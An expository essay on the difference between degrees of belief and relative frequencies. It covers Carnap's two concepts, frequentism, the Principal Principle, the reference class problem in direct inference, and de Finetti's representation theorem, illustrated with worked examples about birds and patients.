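# Degrees of Belief and Relative Frequencies, and How Statistical Relational Models Combine Them

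## What is the difference between a degree of belief and a relative frequency?

In "90% of birds fly", the 90% is a relative frequency, or proportion, which is the share of a class's members that have a certain property. In "Tweety flies with probability 0.9", the 0.9 is a degree of belief, which many authors call a subjective probability. It measures how strongly someone believes that one particular bird flies. Both numbers obey the same mathematical rules, and English has one word for both, so people switch between them without noticing. But neither follows from the other without some further assumption, and philosophers and statisticians have argued about that assumption for a century or so. Logicians and computer scientists joined them later because they wanted to represent both in one formal system. One result is the statistical relational model, a template of general rules with numbers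 attached that yields a probability distribution for any given population.

*Probabilities of the third type* (Weitkämper, 2022) starts with two statements that can both be true: 1% of the population has a disease, and a particular patient, given his symptoms, has it with probability 20%. The 1% is a relative frequency, because it describes how common the disease is in a group. "20% of the people with these symptoms have the disease" would also be a relative frequency, only in a smaller group. The doctor's 20% is a degree of belief about one man, who either has the disease or does not. It would change as soon as his blood test came back, even though nobody's health had changed.

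### Four birds, sixteen worlds

A very small example makes the difference exact. Let the domain, meaning the set of individuals under discussion, consist of four birds: Tweety, Polly, Chip and Opus. A property is something an individual has or lacks by itself, such as flying. A relation holds between individuals, as when one bird is the parent of another. A possible world is one complete specification of which individuals have which properties and relations. With flying as the only property and no relations, each bird flies or does not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 worlds. (Adding the parent relation would bring in 16 ordered pairs of birds and push the count to 2^20, a little over a million.)

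Take the world in which Tweety, Polly and Chip fly and Opus does not. The proportion of flying birds there is

number of birds that fly / number of birds in the domain = 3/4 = 0.75.

The relative frequency of 0.75 is a fact about that world and involves no uncertainty. "Tweety flies" is true there and "Opus flies" is false, so the 0.75 describes only the group.

A degree of belief needs all sixteen worlds, because the believer does not know which of them is the actual one. Give every world w a weight μ(w), never negative, so that the sixteen weights sum to 1. The degree of belief in a statement is then the total weight of the worlds in which it is true:

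P(statement) = sum of μ(w) over all worlds w where the statement holds.

"Tweety flies" is true in eight of the sixteen worlds, and the degree of belief in it depends entirely on their weights. For example, one believer gives every world the same weight, while another thinks that each bird flies with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

| Birds that fly | Number of worlds | Proportion in each | Weight of each world, all alike | Weight of each world, 0.9 per bird |
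|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.6561 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0729 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0081 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0009 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0001 |

The probabilities of the eight worlds in which Tweety flies add up to 0.5 for the believer who treats all worlds alike and 0.9 for the other. With four birds, the proportion that fly can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. So someone can believe to degree 0.9 that Tweety flies while being certain that the proportion of flying birds is some other number.

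Both quantities nevertheless satisfy the axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov laid down in 1933. In their elementary form, these require that no probability is negative, that the whole space has probability 1, and that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events add up. Proportions satisfy them because they are counts divided by a fixed total, so the birds that fly and the birds that don't add up to all the birds. Degrees of belief satisfy them because they are sums of weights. The difference is that proportions divide the total of 1 among the four birds (a quarter each), while degrees of belief divide it among the sixteen worlds. Satisfying the same axioms is only a weak similarity, because length, area and mass satisfy them too once the total is rescaled to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out.

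Relative frequencies satisfy the probability axioms by arithmetic. The standard argument that a person's degrees of belief should also satisfy them uses betting. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that Tweety flies and also to degree 0.6 that Tweety does not. They should then consider $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if Tweety flies, and also for one that pays $1 if Tweety doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and collect $1 whether or not Tweety flies, so they are sure to lose money. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call degrees of belief that rule it out coherent. Williamson (2005), in *Philosophies of Probability*, gives a short proof that coherent betting rates must satisfy the axioms; the converse also holds. Bets are an imperfect measure of belief, because placing a bet can affect its outcome, as when someone who stakes a fortune on sleeping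 well tonight lies awake because of it. For degrees of belief, the axioms are a standard that people ought to meet, and psychologists have found that people often don't.

### Carnap's two concepts

In the first half of the twentieth century, most statisticians held that probability meant frequency, while a minority, including the economist John Maynard Keynes, held that it meant the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued in 1945, and at length in a 1950 book, that the two groups were describing different concepts and that science needs both. He called them probability₁, the "degree of confirmation" of a hypothesis on given evidence, and probability₂, relative frequency in the long run. A statement of probability₂ is an empirical claim, whereas Carnap said in his 1945 lecture *Probability as a Guide in Life* that a statement of probability₁ expresses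 a logical relation between two sentences, similar to implication but weaker.

*Statistical and Inductive Probability* (Carnap, 1955) illustrates the difference with three observers of the same die. The first knows only that it is a regular cube. The second also knows that someone has loaded it heavily towards one face, but not which face. The third knows that the load favours the ace. On Carnap's account, the probability₁ of an ace on the next throw is 1/6 for the first two observers and more than 1/6 for the third, even though the die is the same. If the second observer's six equal probabilities were frequencies, they would contradict what that observer knows, since a loaded die does not show its faces equally often. But they are sensible as betting odds, because the observer has no reason to favour one face over another.

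Carnap's degree of confirmation is the degree of belief that the evidence would justify for anyone who had that evidence and nothing else, whereas a degree of belief belongs to a particular person. David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, thought Carnap was right to distinguish two concepts but chose slightly the wrong pair. Lewis would have replaced confirmation with credence, meaning degree of belief. This difference matters little in the bird example, because both notions put weights on possible worlds. Joseph Halpern's *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* later formalized the distinction between relative frequency and degree of belief in logic, with one probability on the domain and another on the worlds.

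### Counts, long runs and chances

The word "frequency" can refer to more than actual counts. Carnap's claim that an inhabitant of the United States belongs to blood group A with probability p is about an actual count. But when a physicist examines a new die and gives an ace probability 1/6, the claim holds even if someone destroys the die before its first throw. The 1/6 must then be about throws that would have happened, or about the die itself.

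Finite frequentism holds that a probability simply is the actual relative frequency, and Hájek (2010), in *Mises redux-redux*, offers fifteen arguments against it. The most memorable concerns the single case. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of 0 or 1, however fair it is, and a coin tossed an odd number of times is biased by definition. Knowing that 75% of the birds fly also doesn't settle whether Tweety does. Richard von Mises, who built the most developed frequency theory, accepted that "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". This is the most consistent reply a frequentist can give, since a frequency describes a group, not an individual, but it leaves the doctor with no probability for a particular patient.

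Von Mises' own theory used infinite sequences. The probability of heads is the value that the relative frequency would approach if the tossing never stopped. This limit can be any number between 0 and 1, whereas the relative frequency in n tosses can only be a multiple of 1/n. But nobody has ever seen an infinite sequence, and any finite run is compatible with any limit. The limit also depends on the order of the items. Half of the whole numbers are even in the usual order, but if they are listed as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place, the share of even numbers approaches a quarter.

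*Hypothetical Frequencies as Approximations* (Steeger, 2022) gives a good answer to the worry about infinity. It treats the limiting frequency as an approximate description of the roughly stable frequencies in long finite runs, so no infinite sequence is needed. Similarly, the ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r for radius r, which goes to zero as r grows, and zero is an excellent approximation for a huge sphere even though no infinite sphere exists. The account covers only repeatable trials, so it does not address Tweety, and Steeger does not intend it to.

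Physical chance applies to single cases. Karl Popper interpreted statements such as "this radium atom will decay within 1,600 years with probability 1/2" as describing a tendency, or propensity, in the physical situation that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. It is hard to say what fixes the value of a propensity and how anyone could measure it. Williamson gives the example of a particular car's chance of breaking down in the next year. If the whole state of the universe on 1 January fixes that chance, then no other car shares the situation, so there are no other cases in which to count breakdowns.

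Lewis had the most promising reply. On his account, the chances are the probabilities in whichever theory of the world best balances simplicity, strength and fit with what actually happens. A rare atom then gets its chance from a law that covers many kinds of atom, so there don't need to be many atoms identical to it. Critics object that actual events could be misleading about the chances, as when a fair coin lands heads nine times out of ten. Even if Lewis is right, though, chance would be of little use to the doctor. The present chance that the patient has the disease is already 1 if he has it and 0 if he doesn't, so the 20% measures the doctor's uncertainty.

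### Beliefs that ignore the statistics

Degrees of belief apply easily to single cases, but coherence constrains them only weakly. For example, someone might be certain that exactly three of the four birds fly, which leaves four possible worlds, one for each bird that might be grounded. This person assigns 0.99 to the world where Tweety is grounded and divides the remaining 0.01 among the other three. These beliefs satisfy the probability axioms and allow no Dutch book, yet the person believes only to degree 0.01 that Tweety flies while knowing that 75% of the birds do. The person may have seen that Tweety has a broken wing or may have no reason at all, and the beliefs are coherent either way.

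A believer can also end up ignoring the data without being perverse. Suppose the believer who gives all sixteen worlds equal weight watches Tweety, Polly and Chip fly. Two equally weighted worlds remain, one in which Opus flies and one in which Opus doesn't, so their degree of belief that Opus flies is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if they had watched all three fail to fly. Carnap did this calculation with four balls from an urn and concluded that equal weights violate the principle of learning from experience, even though Charles Sanders Peirce and Ludwig Wittgenstein had both recommended them.

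Carnap's alternative gives each of the five possible totals (zero to four birds fly) a probability of 1/5, then divides that fifth equally among the worlds with that total. The world where all four fly gets 1/5, and each world with three flying birds gets 1/20. After seeing the other three birds fly, a believer who starts this way learns from them, and the belief that Opus flies is (1/5) / (1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5. But the initial probabilities depend on the vocabulary. If the flying birds are divided into day-flyers and night-flyers, the initial probability that none of the four flies drops from 1/5 to 1/15, though nobody has learned anything about birds. Carnap's remedy was to fix one list of relevant properties beforehand, which restores consistency, but the answer still depends on the list.

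The better defence of degrees of belief is to treat coherence as a minimum and add a rule that ties belief to the world. Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern subjective theory in 1926, asked how strongly a person ought to expect a yellow toadstool to be unwholesome, and answered: in general, as strongly as the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Written as a condition on beliefs, the rule is

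P(A | the relative frequency of A is x) = x.

Lewis proposed the same rule for chance and called it the Principal Principle. It applies only to someone who has no other information about the outcome, so a person who has seen the coin land heads should not still believe to degree 1/2 that it did. Both rules are sensible, but they do not follow from the probability axioms, so a person can reject them without making a mathematical mistake. The frequency rule is also incomplete, because the frequency must come from a suitable class and the rule does not specify which one.

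### Records about many, decisions about one

Carnap recommended choosing the action with the highest expected gain, which is the sum of each possible gain multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 0.01 probability of winning $200 and a 0.03 probability of winning $50 is worth $2 + $1.50 = $3.50. The same calculation applies to the patient. Suppose, with made-up values, that a treatment does 10 units of good to anyone who has the disease and 1 unit of harm, through side effects, to everyone who takes it. If the patient's probability of having the disease is 20%, the expected gain is 2 − 1 = 1, and the doctor should treat him. If it is 1%, the expected gain is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and the doctor should not. The decision depends on the probability for this patient, but the hospital's records are counts of other people.

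Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, collects several real cases, including Angelina Jolie's account of why she had a preventive double mastectomy. Her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and she added that the risk differs from woman to woman. When the data are too thin to yield a probability for one individual, the usual practice, according to *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024), is to use a group average instead. Dawid also reports a study that scanned the brains of released offenders and followed them for four years. In that time, 52% of those with low activity in the anterior cingulate cortex were rearrested, against 31% of those with high activity. Dawid then asks how to judge the chances of a newly released offender whose activity is low. Besides the low-activity group, with its rate of 52%, this person belongs to groups defined by age, criminal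 record and home town, each with its own rearrest rate.

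## When does a known frequency tell us what to believe about one case?

To give the newly released offender a probability of rearrest, somebody has to pick one of these groups and carry its rate over to one person. Philosophers call this step direct inference. As a rule, it is:

from "c is an A" and "a share r of As are Bs", believe "c is a B" to degree r.

If Eric has jaundice and 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, direct inference gives a degree of belief of 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis. The class A, here the patients with jaundice, is the reference class. Like Ramsey's rule about the toadstools, direct inference doesn't follow from the probability axioms.

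The simplest argument for matching a degree of belief to a known frequency comes from the philosopher Henry Kyburg (1992), in *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference*. Suppose someone knows only that three of four birds fly and that "Tweety" is the name of one of them. The name could belong to any of the four, and in three of those cases "Tweety flies" is true. The share of cases in which the conclusion is true therefore equals the frequency, and the same holds for any other numbers. The argument depends on the believer knowing nothing else about Tweety, because knowing that Tweety had a broken wing, for example, would rule out some of the birds the name could belong to. Kyburg acknowledged this limit, calling his simple cases "ideally impoverished bodies of knowledge that cannot be taken very seriously".

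### The narrowest class with decent statistics

We know many other things about a real person, and each one puts that person in another class. In 1949, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class "for which suitable statistics can be compiled", and most later theories start from this advice. If Eric is 70 and the doctor knows the hepatitis rate among jaundiced patients over 65, that rate replaces the 80%.

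Relying on a frequency while ignoring what else we know about a person can do harm. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so she may have been relying on a frequency. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, and the share of attendants among people out of uniform was zero.

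Thorn argues in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* that narrower classes are better because they make beliefs more accurate under every proper scoring rule, meaning every way of penalising errors that rewards people for stating the probabilities they really hold. One such rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). In the brain-scan study, the rearrest rates were 52% and 31%, so if the two groups were the same size, the overall rate would be 41.5%. Giving everyone a probability of 0.415 would then produce an average squared error of 0.243, while giving each person their own group's rate would produce 0.232. The reduction of 0.011 is the square of 0.105, the distance from each group's rate to the overall rate. Squares are never negative, so splitting a class can never make this score worse.

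That calculation assumes that the group rates are known exactly. If the overall rate is exact but each group's rate comes from a sample of n people, sampling error adds about 0.232/n to the score for the narrow classes. With fewer than about 21 people in each sample, this error outweighs the gain from using the narrow classes, so the broader class scores better. Having "suitable statistics" therefore matters as much in Reichenbach's advice as choosing the "narrowest" class, and the two requirements can conflict because narrower classes often have less data.

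### Eric and the artificial class

Reichenbach's advice can give absurd results when classes are defined artificially. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, point out that Eric also belongs to the class "jaundiced patients without hepatitis, or Eric". If 800 of 1,000 jaundiced patients have hepatitis, this class contains the 200 who don't, plus Eric if he isn't one of them. At most one of its 201 members has hepatitis, so the rate is below 0.5%. The class is narrower than the class of jaundiced patients and has excellent statistics, so the advice implies that Eric almost certainly doesn't have hepatitis. Applied to the class "jaundiced patients with hepatitis, or Eric", the same advice implies that he almost certainly does.

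Both classes include Eric by name, whether or not he is ill, so his membership gives no information about his liver. It is harder to write a general rule that excludes such classes and nothing else. Kyburg and the philosopher John Pollock restricted the allowable classes in different ways, but both effectively banned classes defined with "or". Bacchus and colleagues object that the ban excludes useful data. In their example, the inherited disease Tay-Sachs appears only among Jews of eastern European descent and French Canadians from a certain area, and 2% of babies in the two populations combined have it. A doctor who knows only the combined figure should surely use it for a baby from either population, but the ban forbids this. Kyburg also noticed that his restrictions didn't remove every artificial class.

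In *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock relies on projectibility, a requirement the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced in the 1950s to separate properties that support generalisation from properties that don't. Pollock concedes that nobody has a good analysis of it. The lack of one hardly matters in a hospital, where nobody collects statistics on Eric's artificial class, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants a computer to do direct inference, because the program will consider every class its language can define unless someone restricts it.

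### Magpies and intervals

Statistics often come as ranges. Suppose that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, that between 0% and 99% of magpies chirp, and that Tweety is a magpie. The narrowest class, magpies, gives a degree of belief between 0 and 0.99 that Tweety chirps, which is nearly useless. Oddly, if the magpie range had been 0% to 100%, it would have carried no information. Following Reichenbach's advice, we would then have used the range for birds instead, which gives a much better 0.7 to 0.8.

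Kyburg's strength rule resolves this case. Statistics for a narrower class override those for a broader one only if the two conflict, and they conflict only if one range has both its ends higher than the other's. The range for birds lies entirely inside the range for magpies, so they don't conflict and the believer can keep 0.7 to 0.8. In Kyburg's own example, an insurer with a Mormon applicant can keep using the death rate for the wider population unless it knows that the rate among Mormons is different.

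The strength rule, however, can change its answer sharply when the data barely change. If at most 80% of magpies chirp, the bird range still fits inside the magpie range and the answer is 0.7 to 0.8. If at most 79% do, both ends of the magpie range are lower than those of the bird range, so the ranges conflict and the answer becomes 0 to 0.79. Wallmann, in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision in Direct Inference*, likewise argues that a later version of Kyburg's approach, developed with Choh Man Teng, produces unreasonable probabilities. Thorn, in *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, rejects the idea behind the strength rule. He holds that even minimal frequency information about a narrower class is enough to defeat an inference from the broader one, unless the narrower class is artificial, like Eric's.

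Pollock treats direct inference as defeasible, meaning that a person may draw the conclusion until further information undercuts it. Information undercuts it when it places the individual in a narrower class with a different rate. Other facts should not change the probability. In Pollock's example, a 20-year-old male driver in Maryland has a 0.07 probability of an accident within a year, even after we learn that his girlfriend's name is Martha.

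Pollock defends this default with a theorem about sets. In a set of 10 million objects, 99% of the subsets have a size within 0.08% of 5 million, because there are so many more ways to choose about half the objects. Similarly, if 7% of a huge population have accidents, nearly all of its large subsets have an accident rate very close to 7%. So a subset about which nothing else is known probably has that rate too. The mathematics is solid, but the step from "nearly all subsets" to "this subset" assumes that the subset is typical. People ask about classes such as drivers with a drink problem precisely because those classes might be untypical. The assumption looks fine for Martha's boyfriend because of ordinary knowledge about girlfriends and car accidents, which the theorem doesn't contain.

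### Fred, who belongs to two classes

Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Of people with high cholesterol, 15% get heart disease, and of heavy smokers, 9% do. Neither class contains the other, and nobody has statistics for people who are in both. This is the usual form of the reference class problem, far more common than cases involving artificial classes.

The axioms do not settle the question. Suppose each class has 10,000 people, 1,500 of the first and 900 of the second get heart disease, and 500 people belong to both classes. All 500 could be among the sick, or none of them, without changing either percentage. Any degree of belief from 0 to 1 is therefore consistent with the data. According to Bacchus and colleagues, Kyburg's system also returns this useless interval for Fred. Pollock's earlier theory did no better, since the two inferences defeated each other and left no conclusion.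 Bacchus and colleagues think such results miss the purpose, because Fred's doctor has to decide on a treatment whether or not the statistics agree. Their own method drops reference classes and averages over all the worlds that fit the doctor's information.

Pollock credits Kyburg with a less drastic answer to a similar case: the interval between the two rates, which for Fred would be 0.09 to 0.15. But the right probability need not lie in that interval. In Pollock's example, a patient named Bernard has symptoms that give him a 0.6 probability of having a certain disease. For people with these symptoms, the probability is 0.7 if they test positive on one test and 0.75 if they test positive on another, apparently unrelated one. Bernard tests positive on both. Each result is evidence for the disease, so his probability should be above 0.75.

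To get a number, Pollock uses the rate a in the wider population along with the rates r and s in the two classes:

Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs).

For Bernard, with r = 0.7, s = 0.75 and a = 0.6, the formula gives 0.21/0.255, or about 0.82. (Pollock prints 0.875, which is the value for a = 0.5.) Fred's result depends heavily on a. If 5% of the whole population get heart disease, both of Fred's habits are associated with above-average rates, and the formula gives him 0.25. If 20% do, both habits are associated with below-average rates, and it gives him 0.07. Both of these results are outside the 9% to 15% range.

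The formula is equivalent to assuming that high cholesterol and heavy smoking are independent among people who get heart disease, and also among those who don't. Pollock again defends it by counting. Of all the ways to choose classes with the given rates from a huge population, nearly all produce an overlap with a rate close to Y. This is a reasonable default for two unrelated tests. It is less reasonable for Fred, whose two risk factors may well share causes or make each other worse, and a cardiologist who knows that they do should drop the formula. Pollock would agree, since the inference is only defeasible, but this means the formula works best when little is known about how the factors are related.

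Some relevant information isn't about a class. Suppose Eric's doctor hasn't examined him but knows that everyone with hepatitis has jaundice and that 10% of the people in Eric's town have jaundice. The doctor's degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis then cannot exceed 0.1, even without any hepatitis statistics for the town. Bacchus and colleagues note that Kyburg and Pollock both allowed for statements known to be equivalent, but not for one-way implications such as hepatitis implying jaundice. The more a doctor knows about how diseases work, the harder it gets to find one class that reflects all of that knowledge.

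### Chance and the Principal Principle

One way to avoid choosing a class is to start from a probability that already belongs to the single case. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, does this with physical chance. Lewis's Principal Principle is

C(A | X and E) = x.

Here C is any reasonable initial set of degrees of belief, A is a statement such as "the coin tossed at noon lands heads", X is the statement that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any further evidence that is admissible at that time. Someone who is sure that the chance of heads is 50% should believe in heads to degree 0.5, even if they know that the coin has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, because those tosses are evidence about the next one only through what they show about its chance. In practice, such a record would make anyone less sure that the coin is fair, and the principle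 also applies to people who are unsure of the chance. A person who gives belief 0.27 to a chance of 50%, 0.22 to a chance of 35% and 0.51 to a chance of 80% should believe in heads to degree 0.135 + 0.077 + 0.408 = 0.62.

The proviso about admissible evidence excludes more than having seen the result. If a reliable witness reports after noon that the coin landed heads, belief in heads should be close to 1. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* points out that a crystal ball that reliably showed the future would have the same effect. Without the proviso, the principle would contradict the probability axioms. Schwarz proves this in *Can evidence be inadmissible?* by noting that if E includes "not A", the probability of A given E is 0 whatever x is. Lewis did not define admissibility, but he suggested that facts about history up to the time in question and facts about how chances depend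 on history are generally admissible.

(Lewis later replaced the principle with a variant. On his account, the chances depend on the whole pattern of events, including future ones, so a theory of chance can give a small chance to a future that would make the theory itself false. Someone certain of the theory must give that future a degree of belief of 0, while the original principle demands the small positive number.)

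Lewis deliberately wrote the principle for chance, not frequency. A frequency is always relative to a class of cases, but the chance that this coin lands heads at noon is a single number whether or not other coins like it exist. Chances also change with time. In Lewis's example, someone choosing turns in a labyrinth by coin toss has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon when they enter at 11:00, and a 26% chance at 11:30 after some bad turns.

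Another reason is that past cases are admissible evidence when a belief rests on a chance, but can be inadmissible when it rests on the frequency in a finite population, because they are part of that population and count toward its total. Suppose someone knows that exactly three of the four birds fly and has watched Tweety, Polly and Chip fly. They should then believe to degree 0, not 0.75, that Opus flies.

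So applying the principle to frequencies requires an extra assumption. One option is to assume that the cases are all trials with the same chance, which makes the observed frequency evidence about that chance. Suppose the person with three opinions about the coin now learns of the 86 heads in 100 tosses. This record is about a trillion times more probable if the chance is 80% than if it is 50%, and it is even less probable if the chance is 35%. Nearly all of their belief therefore moves to the 80% hypothesis, and their degree of belief in heads on the next toss rises from 0.62 to almost exactly 0.8. Another option is to leave chance out and require only that the person's beliefs treat the cases as interchangeable, a condition called exchangeability.

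Either assumption is easy to accept for tosses of one coin. But patients differ in age, diet and genes, and deciding which of them had the same chance as Eric means choosing a reference class.

### Everybody's problem

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem, usually blamed on frequentism, also affects the other interpretations of probability. The classical interpretation defines probability as a share of equally possible cases, so the probability depends on how one divides up the cases. On the logical interpretation, the probability of a hypothesis varies with the evidence. A propensity belongs to a type of set-up, so somebody has to decide which features define the type. Subjectivists face the problem as soon as they say that beliefs should follow frequencies, as Ramsey did with the toadstools.

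Some versions of these theories avoid the reference class problem, such as a subjectivism that demands only coherence. Hájek calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why probability should guide decisions. That seems right about subjectivism of this kind, which lets people ignore the statistics altogether.

Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion. The probability of heart disease given high cholesterol and the probability given heavy smoking are then two different quantities, so 15% and 9% do not contradict each other. On this view, there is also no further quantity that is "the" probability that Fred gets heart disease. Hájek concedes that this answers only the metaphysical half of the problem, because Fred still has to know which conditional probability to act on.

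A subjectivist would tell Fred to condition on everything he knows. This is good advice, and it removes the choice between classes, but no hospital has statistics on people exactly like Fred, so his resulting beliefs depend largely on the degrees of belief he started with. In a recent version of this argument in medicine, Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should read probabilities about individual patients as degrees of belief, which would avoid several difficulties. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this doesn't answer the main question of what objective considerations ought to constrain those beliefs.

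### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem has no general solution for one individual, and illustrate it with a case they quote from Renée Bolinger. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Ten spectators are former Boy Scouts, and nine of them paid. Three are Canadians, and two of them paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether we class him as a spectator, a former Boy Scout or a Canadian.

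These particular counts show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one payer was both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. None of the three rates is enough to show this, because each uses only part of the data. Bacchus and colleagues object to reference classes in general for this reason. If eleven or more people had paid, the deduction would fail and the puzzle would remain.

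Roth and Tolbert's main claim is that the problem shrinks when someone makes predictions about many people. Two models that predict hospital readmissions could both be right on average for every class anyone has thought to check and still disagree about many individual patients. But the patients on whom they disagree are also a reference class, and the hospital can look up what happened to them. If, in one large group of these patients, the first model predicts 0.3 on average, the second predicts 0.5, and 45% are readmitted, then the first model is off by 0.15 and the second by 0.05. At least one model had to be wrong about this group's average, whatever the outcome. Raising the first model's predictions for the group by 0.15 lowers its average squared error there by 0.15², or 0.0225.

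The hospital then repeats the procedure on the next region of disagreement. Each correction lowers the error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process must eventually stop. It stops only when large disagreements have become rare. For two models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert estimate that the process takes about 800 rounds and fewer than 34,000 patient records. With 95% confidence, the corrected models then agree to within 0.05 on 95% of patients.

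This is an advance because a hospital never has to choose arbitrarily between two equally well-supported models that treat many patients differently. But the two models can still make quite different predictions for the remaining 5% of patients, and they can agree without distinguishing one patient from another. For example, two models that both give every patient the hospital average agree perfectly. The method also needs records of individual patients, including some who resemble the patient in question, so Fred's doctor, who has only two published percentages, can't use it.

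## When do beliefs about individuals settle beliefs about frequencies?

A hospital can check a prediction model by comparing its average prediction for a group with the share of the group who are readmitted, and the two may differ. Within one person's beliefs, the matching quantities always agree. Let F be the proportion of n birds that fly. The person's expected value of F, written E[F], is the proportion in each possible world multiplied by that world's weight, added up over all worlds. Then

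E[F] = (P(bird 1 flies) + P(bird 2 flies) + … + P(bird n flies)) / n.

The expected proportion equals the average of the single-case probabilities, as we can show by changing the order of a sum. A world of weight μ(w) in which k birds fly contributes μ(w) × k/n to E[F], which is μ(w)/n for each bird that flies there. If we add up by bird instead of by world, Tweety's total is the sum of μ(w)/n over the worlds in which Tweety flies, which is P(Tweety flies)/n.

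The identity follows from the axioms alone, so it holds for unreasonable beliefs too. The person who is certain that exactly three of the four birds fly, but believes only to degree 0.01 that Tweety does, has a degree of belief of about 0.9967 for each of the other three. The average is still (0.01 + 3 × 0.9967)/4 ≈ 0.75. The identity fixes this average but not the degree of belief for each bird.

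That freedom disappears if beliefs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping individuals never changes a probability. "Tweety flies and Opus doesn't" is then as probable as "Opus flies and Tweety doesn't". With four birds, any two worlds with the same number of flying birds are equally probable, so five numbers, one for each possible total, determine the probabilities of all sixteen worlds. Every bird also has the same probability of flying, which must equal E[F], the expected fraction of birds that fly.

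Learning the proportion F doesn't disturb the symmetry, because swapping birds leaves F the same. So if someone with exchangeable beliefs learns that F = x and nothing else, they must believe to degree x that Tweety flies, as Ramsey's rule requires. Someone who is already sure that F = x doesn't need exchangeable beliefs to reach this result. If they give every bird the same probability, it must be x, whatever they think about pairs of birds. Jeffrey (2004), in *Subjective Probability*, credits the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti with a similarly undemanding approach, "minimalism", in which a person's probabilities can have large gaps.

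### Two people who agree about every bird

Going from beliefs about each bird to beliefs about the proportion is harder. Suppose there are 100 birds. Agent A thinks each flies with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Agent B has heard that all 100 belong to one species and is 90% sure that this species can fly, so B assigns probability 0.9 to "all fly" and 0.1 to "none fly".

| Degree of belief that… | Agent A | Agent B |
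|---|---|---|
| a given bird flies | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| two given birds both fly | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| all 100 fly | 0.00003 | 0.9 |
| between 85 and 95 fly | 0.94 | 0 |
| a second bird flies, after seeing one fly | 0.9 | 1 |
| a second bird flies, after seeing one fail to fly | 0.9 | 0 |

Both agents have exchangeable beliefs and an expected proportion of 0.9. But A thinks the proportion is about 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while B is certain that it is not 0.9. Although A rules out no proportion, independence makes A very confident about the frequency, and observing one bird does not change A's beliefs about the next.

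The agents first come apart over pairs. If p is the probability that one given bird flies and p₂ the probability that two given birds both fly, then for exchangeable beliefs

variance of F = p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n)(p₂ − p²).

For A, p₂ = p², so only the first term remains, giving a variance of 0.0009 and a standard deviation of 0.03. For B, p₂ − p² = 0.09, so the variance is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Beliefs about single birds therefore determine the expected frequency, and beliefs about pairs also determine its standard deviation. To determine an exchangeable believer's full distribution over the frequency, we need the probability that k given birds all fly, for every k from 1 to 100.

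### De Finetti's theorem

Statisticians often describe a coin's tosses as independent, with an "unknown probability" of heads. This was a problem for de Finetti, who held that probability exists only as someone's degree of belief. A person knows their own degree of belief, and the tosses aren't independent for someone learning about the coin, since each toss changes what they expect of the next. In a 1974 preface, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, de Finetti added that frequentists can barely define "equally probable" or "independent" for individual events.

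De Finetti's representation theorem, which he proved around 1930, gives the subjectivist a replacement. Suppose someone's beliefs about an infinite sequence of yes-or-no events are exchangeable, however many of the events we consider. Then they are certain that the relative frequency settles down to some limit θ, and for any particular sequence of n results with r successes,

P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ θ^r (1 − θ)^(n−r) dM(θ).

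M is the person's distribution of belief over the possible values of θ. The integral averages the probability that independent tosses of a coin with bias θ would produce the sequence, weighting each θ by the person's belief in it. For A, M puts all its weight on θ = 0.9, while for B it puts 0.9 on θ = 1 and 0.1 on θ = 0. The person who thought a coin's chance of heads might be 50%, 35% or 80% had a mixture of this kind, and someone who doesn't believe in chances can have the same beliefs about the tosses.

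So a subjectivist can talk about an unknown θ without believing in chances, because θ is a long-run frequency and M is an ordinary set of beliefs about it. The theorem derives M from exchangeability, so M is not an extra assumption.

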